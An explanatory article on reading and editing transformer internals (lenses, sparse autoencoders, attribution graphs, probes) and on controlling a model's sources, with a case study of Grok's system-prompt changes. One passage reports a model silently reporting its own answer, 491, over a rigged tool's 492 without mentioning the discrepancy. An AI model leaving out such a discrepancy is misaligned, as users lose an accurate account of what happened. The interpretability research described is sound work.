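# Reading and editing the internal layers of transformers to control where their facts come from

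## How transformers hold facts and which sources they can draw on

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok build on it. To write an answer, a chatbot's software runs this computation repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time.

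A fact in a model's answer can come from the context or from parametric memory. The context is the text in the prompt, including any documents that a search tool has fetched. Parametric memory is what the model can answer from its weights alone, which are numbers set during training, usually on trillions of words of text. Many people want some control over where a model's facts come from. A company may want answers only from its own documents, a developer may need to correct an outdated fact, and a government or an owner may object to a particular publisher. How much control they can have depends on how the network stores and recalls facts.

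### What a transformer does with "The capital of France is"

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and researchers still use it because it is small and public. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and it splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In the largest version, GPT-2 XL, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

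From here on the model keeps one vector at each token position. This is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, a block does this to the vector x at a position:

x becomes x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x then becomes x + MLP(x)

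Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention layer computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector. It then adds up the values from that position and every earlier one, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the position's query. The vector at "is" starts out with no information about France. Attention layers can bring that information over from the vector at "France", which by then may also have picked up information from "capital".

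An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), applies a function that pushes most negative entries close to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 1,600 numbers. In symbols, MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x). One can picture each row of W₁ as a pattern and the matching column of W₂ as what the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present. If a row responds to "France", its matching column could add something that favours "Paris". In real networks, though, a fact usually involves many rows in several layers. Networks also seem to pack in more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, a hypothesis called superposition. Still, the picture explains why many editing methods change MLP layers.

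After the last block the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over the vocabulary

If "Paris" scores 5 points above "Lyon", its probability is about 148 times as high. Words like "a" and "the" can also score well, because many sentences continue with them. Experimenters therefore often compare only the scores of two candidate answers.

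If the prompt opens with an invented news item in which France moves its capital to Lyon, attention can carry "Lyon" forward to the last position, while other layers still add information that favours "Paris". The network adds both contributions to the same vector and has no switch that selects prompt or memory, so the scores depend on their sum.

### Activations and weights

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at some layer for a given input. GPT-2 XL's residual stream holds 1,600 activations per token after each of the model's 48 blocks, so the five tokens above produce 5 × 48 × 1,600 = 384,000 activations. These change with the prompt, while the model's weights, about 1.5 billion of them, stay the same for every prompt and user until someone trains or edits the model.

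Replacing an activation affects a single run, while changing a weight affects every later run, including runs on questions nobody anticipated. A system prompt, the text that an operator places before each conversation, is part of the context. It can change a chatbot's answers a great deal, but only through the activations, so the earlier behaviour returns when the operator deletes it.

### Why a fact in the weights has no label of origin

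Training begins with random weights. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and computes for every weight which small change would have made the actual text more probable. It makes that change and moves on to the next batch. After T batches the weights are

θ_T = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

where each Δ is itself an average over the documents in one batch. The model keeps only the total. Nothing in the total records which terms went into it, just as a bank balance does not record who made the deposits.

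A log of every training step would not fully show where the model learned a fact either, because each document's effect depends on what came before it. When the right next token is "Paris" and the model already gives it probability p, the training signal on its score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Very many web pages give Paris as the capital of France. Those that happened to come early accounted for most of the learning, but the later ones would have done the same had they come first, so there may be no good answer to which page the model learned it from.

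This repetition also limits what a developer gains by leaving a publisher out of the training data. If one newspaper is missing, its widely reported facts still appear in other papers, encyclopedias and forums. Leaving out a network of sites has much more effect on claims that appear nowhere else. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, puts the state media share of Uyghur web data at 17.8%, the highest of any language it covers. Leaving state media out of Uyghur data would probably remove more facts that have no other source than it would in other languages.

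Exact wording can sometimes reveal a source when the fact alone does not. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) documented state-coordinated media in open training data and traced its influence through training experiments and audits of commercial models. They also found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result they describe as correlational. Solomon Messing, a coauthor, later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media, and they completed the phrases substantially more often than the models in the paper had. Such a completion is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but it does not identify which copy the model learned from, and the researchers needed open training data to make the link.

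### Three requests that people confuse

Controlling a model's sources can mean making it follow the prompt instead of its memory, changing or removing one fact, or stopping it from drawing on a particular publisher or document. A method that works for one of these goals may not help with the others.

A company that supplies this month's price list wants the model to follow the prompt rather than use last year's prices. The answer should change when the document does, so replacing Lyon with Marseille in the invented news item should change the answer to Marseille. If the document lacks the answer, the model should report that instead of filling the gap from memory. Without the document, the answer should still be Paris. A test in which the document and the model's memory agree can't show which one the model used, because the answer would be the same either way.

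Changing one fact means changing the model's weights. When a country elects a new president, for example, a developer may want the model to give the new name without help from the prompt. The edit succeeds if the model still gives the new answer when people rephrase the question, correctly answers questions that depend on it (such as the name of the president's spouse), and keeps neighbouring facts unchanged. If the goal is to remove a fact, indirect questions should also fail to retrieve the old answer. Success does not depend on whether the edited fact matches what any publisher printed.

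Dropping a publisher or document is the hardest of the three to define. The usual standard is that the model should behave like one trained on the same data without that source. By this standard, the model still answers "Paris", even if the publisher printed it a thousand times, and only the answers that depended on the publisher change. A model like that rarely exists for comparison, because making it would take another full training run. Developers can filter out a source before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with Russian state propaganda. After training, they need unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

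A publisher's claims can also reach a model's answer through the context, for example in search results, and blocking them there doesn't change the weights. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that assesses news sites, includes a small test of such blocking on Anthropic's Claude. Without a block list, sites aligned with the Russian state appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers. With a list of 191 blocked sites, they appeared for one. Claude agreed with the contested claims in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, numbers GDI considers too small to show a difference. The claims may have come from other websites or from the weights, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

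### The case of Grok

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, and is part of his social network X. In June 2025 it told a user that more political violence in the United States had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Musk called this false and wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media", although Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that the answer cited government data. Musk also objected to Grok's use of Media Matters and Rolling Stone. He wrote to it, "Your sourcing is terrible," in a post reproduced by Musk Watch, a newsletter critical of him.

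One reported response was to change the system prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI instructed Grok in July to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the change. In February, the prompt had restricted sources more directly, with an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it.

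The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper measured the effect of such instructions. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the data pointed to the left. By July 11, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts, not the weights, caused the slant. The leftward moves suggest that the control was rather crude.

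Search results also influenced Grok's answers. In July 2025 xAI explained that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, xAI again responded by adjusting the prompts. But prompts may not explain everything that happened that month. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Messing said that a change in training was a likelier explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts, but that outsiders could not be sure without knowing the training data.

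Musk's other response was a plan to rewrite the training data. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* reported that he wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and "then retrain on that". Nick Frosst, a cofounder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining from scratch to remove what Musk disliked would be expensive and would almost certainly make the model worse. Another executive, Dan Neely of Vermillio, suggested that xAI could adjust the weights for particular topics, but he was an outsider describing what was possible. xAI and Musk had announced new prompts and retraining, but no edits to Grok's internal layers. Rewriting the data might also fail to remove a publisher's influence, because the model doing the rewriting learned from the old data and could carry material from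 the disputed outlets into the new text without naming them.

The same concern applies to state propaganda in any chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six popular chatbots debunked false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives about three-quarters of the time. But GDI, which chose topics with little mainstream coverage, found that Claude and Mistral repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers, though Claude added a caution or rebuttal far more often than Mistral. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that in tests by Reporters Without Borders, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions when asked, while Meta AI refused.

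### The order of the work

To control a model from the inside, researchers first work out what the activations at a given layer represent. They train probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, and check whether the model actually uses what a probe detects. To find where the model recalls a fact, they use patching, which replaces activations with ones from another run to see whether the answer changes. Model editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer. Researchers then test whether the change holds and what happens after thousands of edits. Steering leaves the weights as they are and adds or removes a vector while the model runs, for instance to favour the prompt over memory. Controlling which publishers a model draws on requires different tools. Training data attribution estimates which documents an output depended on, and other methods remove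 a source after training or keep it separate from the start.

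## Reading what an internal layer represents

When GPT-2 XL processes "The capital of France is", a researcher can record the activations at "is" after any block, but these are unlabeled numbers. To find out whether the model is drawing on its prompt or its memory, the researcher first has to work out which features the numbers represent. Several tools help with this by producing a list of words, a diagram or a paragraph of text, but all of them miss part of what the layer represents.

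### Why a layer is hard to read

A neuron is one entry in the long list of numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two matrices. Some neurons have a clear meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments that found neurons responding to French text. Switching off one of them raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Other neurons each respond to unrelated things, such as a particular compound word and several phrases that don't involve it.

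Sometimes this mixing is harmless. Suppose one feature's direction lies halfway between the axes of two neurons, and another feature's direction is at right angles to it. Both neurons then respond to both features, but anyone who knows the two directions can still read each feature perfectly.

Superposition is a more serious problem. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can lie at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with others. The smallest interesting case is a layer with two numbers and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

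w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. To read the first feature, one multiplies the matching entries of w₁ and h and adds them up:

w₁ · h = f₁ − 0.5 f₂ − 0.5 f₃

Each feature's reading includes −0.5 times the strength of each of the other features. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. When strengths can't be negative, replacing the negative readings with zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its true strength. If all three are equally strong, the vectors cancel and h is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no method can tell these two cases apart.

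Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues (2022), whose work the survey covers, found this triangle when they trained small networks to store more features than the networks had dimensions.

In a large model each overlap can be much smaller, but there are more of them. If GPT-2 XL stored 16,000 features in its 1,600 dimensions, a bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that at least one pair would overlap by 0.024 or more. If 100 other features were present at strength 1, each overlapping by that much with a random sign, the reading would typically be off by about 0.24. According to the survey, a single fixed linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows with nearly the square of the number of features present at once. A method that searches for a small set of features that would explain the activation needs a number that grows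 roughly in proportion to the number of features present.

Depth causes two further difficulties. The network changes how it represents things from layer to layer, so a direction that represents "France" in block 10 may mean little in block 40. It also spreads its computation over many layers. It can compute a result in an early block and use it in a later one, or build up a feature gradually, so a tool applied to one layer captures only one stage of the computation.

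### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the transformer's last step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, and applies it early, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. If W_U is the matrix that this step uses and norm is the model's usual rescaling, then

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens, which takes almost no compute to produce. If "Paris" is near the top at block 35 of GPT-2 XL, the residual stream there already favours that answer.

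The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer, which is reasonable near the end of the network but fails earlier. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this with a separate linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer while the model is still working out an intermediate step. They considered the plain logit lens more useful, though less reliable in early layers.

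Reading "Paris" from an internal layer doesn't show whether the word came from the prompt or the weights, since the network adds both contributions to the same vector. To tell, a researcher has to trace the word back through the network or change something and see whether the answer changes.

### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

The logit lens can only find features that correspond to output words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of words in advance. It is a small network that researchers train on a large number of activations from one layer, to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions:

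z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The list z is much longer than h, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and z gives the strength of each one. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few entries of z active. A person or another language model labels an entry by looking at the texts on which that entry is strongest.

SAEs can be very large. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever active, and it reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations across texts. Training Google's Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, required more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

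An SAE leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct, and it describes a vector without explaining how the network computed it. It also assumes that each feature is a single direction, which isn't always true. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that Mistral-7B arranges the months in a ring, in calendar order, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A standard SAE split the ring mainly across 12 entries. The paper's version, which gives each feature a small group of directions, needed two groups but reconstructs activations less accurately.

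Other critics doubt that good scores on standard tests mean much. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values and trained only the rest. On the usual test of labels, in which a language model predicts from a description when an entry will be active, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. On one test of editing the model's answers, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The same researchers also built artificial data with 3,200 known features. Two popular SAE designs reproduced about two-thirds of the variance but found only three of the features, although a design called TopK found nearly all of them. In separate comparisons, simpler methods such as prompting and trained probes did better than SAEs at detecting concepts and steering models.

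A good score from a partly frozen SAE doesn't show that training is useless, because the other parts can still learn. Some tests do separate trained directions from random ones. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues (2025) tried to control which name the model gives as the recipient of an object, and an SAE with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a model that predicts chess moves. The best ones recovered the board position with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random network, though simple linear probes reached 0.98.

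Newer designs also fix some known faults. One is absorption, in which a general entry, such as "starts with S", does not activate on a word because a more specific entry activates instead. The Matryoshka design reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

The criticism seems strongest against treating a labelled entry as an established fact about the model. An SAE is still useful for suggesting features nobody thought to look for, provided someone then tests whether changing the feature changes the output.

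### Attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder imitates the network's MLP layers, so it can help explain how one feature leads to another. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature affected the others and the final answer. In the simplest case, the direct effect of an active feature i on a later active feature j is

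(strength of i) × (the direction i writes · the direction j reads)

Only the strength depends on the prompt. The rest comes from the transcoder's weights.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A weaker path also led directly from Dallas to Austin. The prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so both came from parametric memory, but the graph can't show which documents the model learned them from.

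Shi and colleagues report that the researchers judged their graphs to give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the method often fails is that the transcoder is only an approximation. The graph includes "error nodes" for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so that the total matches the original model exactly on that prompt. In an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence, weighted by path strength, ran through these unexplained nodes, and the share rose to 63% with a separate transcoder for each layer.

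The graph also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. It can show what happened after attention moved information to a position, but not why attention moved that information. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to know why a model followed or ignored a document in its prompt.

### Natural language autoencoders

Word lists and graphs still need interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text. A copy of the model under study, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

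‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The two copies first train on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, after which they recover about 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards explanations that let the reconstructor recover more, which raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

In one of their cases, the context conflicted with the model's own calculation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had computed 491 before the tool replied and later drew on that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model attended to both numbers when it answered, but more strongly to its own.

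In another case, explanations helped the team find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly described the user as really being a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They confirmed this by searching the data.

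The explanations also contain many false claims. Training rewards only reconstruction, and the rate of false claims about the prompt stayed roughly flat while other measures improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. General themes are more often right than details, and claims that recur at several positions are more reliable than those that appear once. Editing an explanation and converting it back into an activation can steer the model, which suggests that the explanations capture something real about the activations. In one test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation of a planned rhyme, and the model's poem changed to match about half the time.

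Each natural language autoencoder covers a single layer, which in these experiments was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its explanations are easy to read and can express ideas that no single word captures, but checking them requires other methods.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of words, but it first measures how each layer affects the model's output. For layer ℓ, it computes

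J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′. The expression being averaged is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how fast the i-th number at the end changes when someone slightly changes the j-th number at layer ℓ. For GPT-2 XL, the matrix would have 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns. The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The reading is then

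Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might output at some point, even if they don't come next. The slopes on a single prompt mix the model's general tendency to output a word with whatever it is doing with that word on that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general tendency.

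The lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so together these directions could describe any activation. The researchers therefore define the readable part of an activation, which they call its J-space component, as the closest match they can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and the rest has no clear reading in words.

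#### What it shows at each depth

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the layers renumbered from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they name concepts the model is working with, and the same concept often persists over many positions. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the next word of the output.

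In one experiment, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the readout was "fruit", "thinking" and "orange" in the middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

The noise at the start has two possible explanations. The early layers may not yet represent anything the model could put into words, or they may represent it in a form the lens can't read, because the lens relates every layer to the last one and the early layers are furthest from it. A test that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that the representation does change near layer 38. The researchers replaced a country's name in the input with a blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it settled near one country or the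 other.

#### Swapping what the model has in mind

To test whether the readable part affects the output, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept from prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}", subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a readable component, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder.

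Swapping the readable component of one concept for that of another put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. Using the lens's own directions for the two words raised the rate to 88%. Repeating the 5% test with the relevant readable directions held at their original values reduced the effect to zero, so the remainder's small effect seems to have worked through the readable part.

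Some advantage is unsurprising in this test, because it concerns what the model names when asked and the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. The more interesting tests involve words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 prompts that needed an unstated step of this kind, swapping the readable component made the expected new answer the model's top prediction in 61% of trials. Swapping the remaining component did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the readable directions fixed.

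Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But the simple swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and a swap of double strength succeeded in 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Most failures occurred where the original concept had only a weak reading before the swap.

#### What survives without the readable part

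The researchers also suppressed the readable part by removing the ten strongest word directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its summaries, translations and sonnets fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

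The evidence on factual questions is mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the readable part. But in the paper's own tests, scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, were among those that fell sharply. Multiple-choice scores may hold up because the prompt already contains the candidate answers. A model may still be able to use a fact that the lens doesn't show.

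Another experiment shows that the same information can take different routes through a model. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part of the model's representation. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings in every case, but it affected the output only when the model had to name the language or reason about it.

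#### What the lens leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear. The readings also lack structure, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who can't say whether these are noise or something they fail to recognise. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the readable part.

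Shi and colleagues add that the lens relies on small changes having proportional effects, so it can miss effects that aren't proportional. They also point out that the main results come from a company's own closed models, and that they had found no independent replication when they wrote their survey. Anthropic has released code and a demonstration on open models, so other groups can now try the method.

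### What happens at different depths

The Jacobian lens can also show the intermediate results of a calculation across layers. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, the lens ranks 21 first around layer 71 and 42 first about eight layers later. It ranks 49 first only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with patching that the calculation depends on these layers in this order.

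Factual questions follow a similar sequence. In the prompts with an unstated step, swapping the intermediate concept worked at a depth about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This counts against the objection that the direction for "spider" just contains some "eight", because both swaps would then work at the same depth.

The order of the steps limits where an intervention can work. Changing "spider" to "ant" after the model has already used "spider" to find the number of legs would have little effect on the answer. The network also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do in a single pass. The model can get around this limit by writing the steps out, because it can then read its earlier results from the context. On a set of school maths problems, suppressing the readable part hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its working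 than when it answered directly.

The network seems to favour readable directions when it passes information on. MLP layers in the middle of the network amplify these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers also found that a small group of attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, copies readable content between positions. When they switched off the 1% of heads that did this most, 67% of the words in the lens's top 25 stayed there at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, so what the lens reads can change a good deal while the output mostly stays the same.

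To find the layers where a model recalls a particular fact, researchers usually turn to causal tracing, a form of patching.

### Two features for "green"

A feature can be active and easy to label yet play no part in the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and looked at two cross-layer transcoder features active on the same token of the prompt. Both features activated most strongly on code involving the colour green, and both mainly raised the scores of words related to green. From these descriptions, either could have been responsible for the answer "Green". Inhibiting one of them, Feature B, changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other, Feature A, had no effect.

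The two features differ in which later features they affect. Feature A connects to features that write the six-character codes web pages use for colours. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that directly promotes the word "green". To test whether Feature A matters for writing colour codes, the researchers asked the model for the code for green. This time, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Feature A does represent green, but the model uses it to write colour codes rather than to name colours.

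To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 from the example texts alone. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, and adding the later features as well improved it to 0.355. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. Even with all the descriptions, the ranking was often wrong, so the researchers still had to inhibit each feature on the prompt to find out which one changed the answer.

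## Training a probe and judging what it shows

The tools in the previous section find features without labels, so someone then has to work out what each feature represents. A probe is trained to detect a property that a researcher has already chosen, such as whether a statement is true. An operator might want a probe that predicts whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from the model's memory. Much of the evidence on how far to trust a probe's output comes from truth probes.

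### Fitting a probe

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" and labels each one true or false. The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position as a vector h. Some of the labeled vectors, often 20% or 30%, are set aside for testing.

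The most common kind of probe is logistic regression, which learns a direction w and an offset b:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With s = 1 for a true statement and s = −1 for a false one, training chooses w and b to minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−s(w · h + b))) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalizes a long w, so the probe relies less on chance patterns in the sample.

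A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones:

θ = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

The probe's score for a new statement is θ · h, after subtracting the overall average from h.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. Suppose each activation in a layer has only two numbers, and truth contributes (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. An unrelated feature, such as a formal tone, adds (0.6, 0.8) when present and (−0.6, −0.8) when absent. If formal tone is equally common in true and false statements, it averages out, and the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly along the truth direction. Logistic regression with a small penalty settles near the direction (0.8, −0.6), because tone does not change an activation's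 component along it. Logistic regression therefore classifies similar data better, but its direction is about 37 degrees away from truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed the difference of means for this reason.

Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards, so its output is related to truth but with the opposite sign.

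The held-out test matters because a probe can fit its training data too easily. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 statements about cities, using activations of 4,096 numbers each from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. With more numbers per activation than statements, some direction will nearly always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random.

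### Choosing a layer, a position and a training set

Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which layer and position to probe. They gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. Then they copied in activations, one at a time, from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far each copy moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that affected the answer were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on activations from the end of the statement.

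A method that needs less computation is to compare layers by how far apart the true and false statements are, relative to the spread within each group. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that this ratio peaked at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the older Llama 2 7B, only statements about Spanish vocabulary had a clear peak.

Most researchers read activations at the last token, because no earlier position can have information about the whole statement. Even the choice between the last word and the full stop can matter. Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that activations at the last word grouped by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or not.

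The training set determines what the probe can learn. In a list of simple statements about cities, the true ones pair names that often occur together, such as Beijing and China, so a probe that detected only this association would do as well as one that detected truth. Adding negated statements separates the two, since "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but still pairs the associated names. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's own answers, balancing the training labels so that the answer alone can't be used to predict the label.

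### Learning something that merely accompanies the target

A high score on held-out data doesn't show that the probe detects its target, because the test data usually contain the same accidental patterns as the training data. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the second problem. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo's activations would not be expected to encode these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

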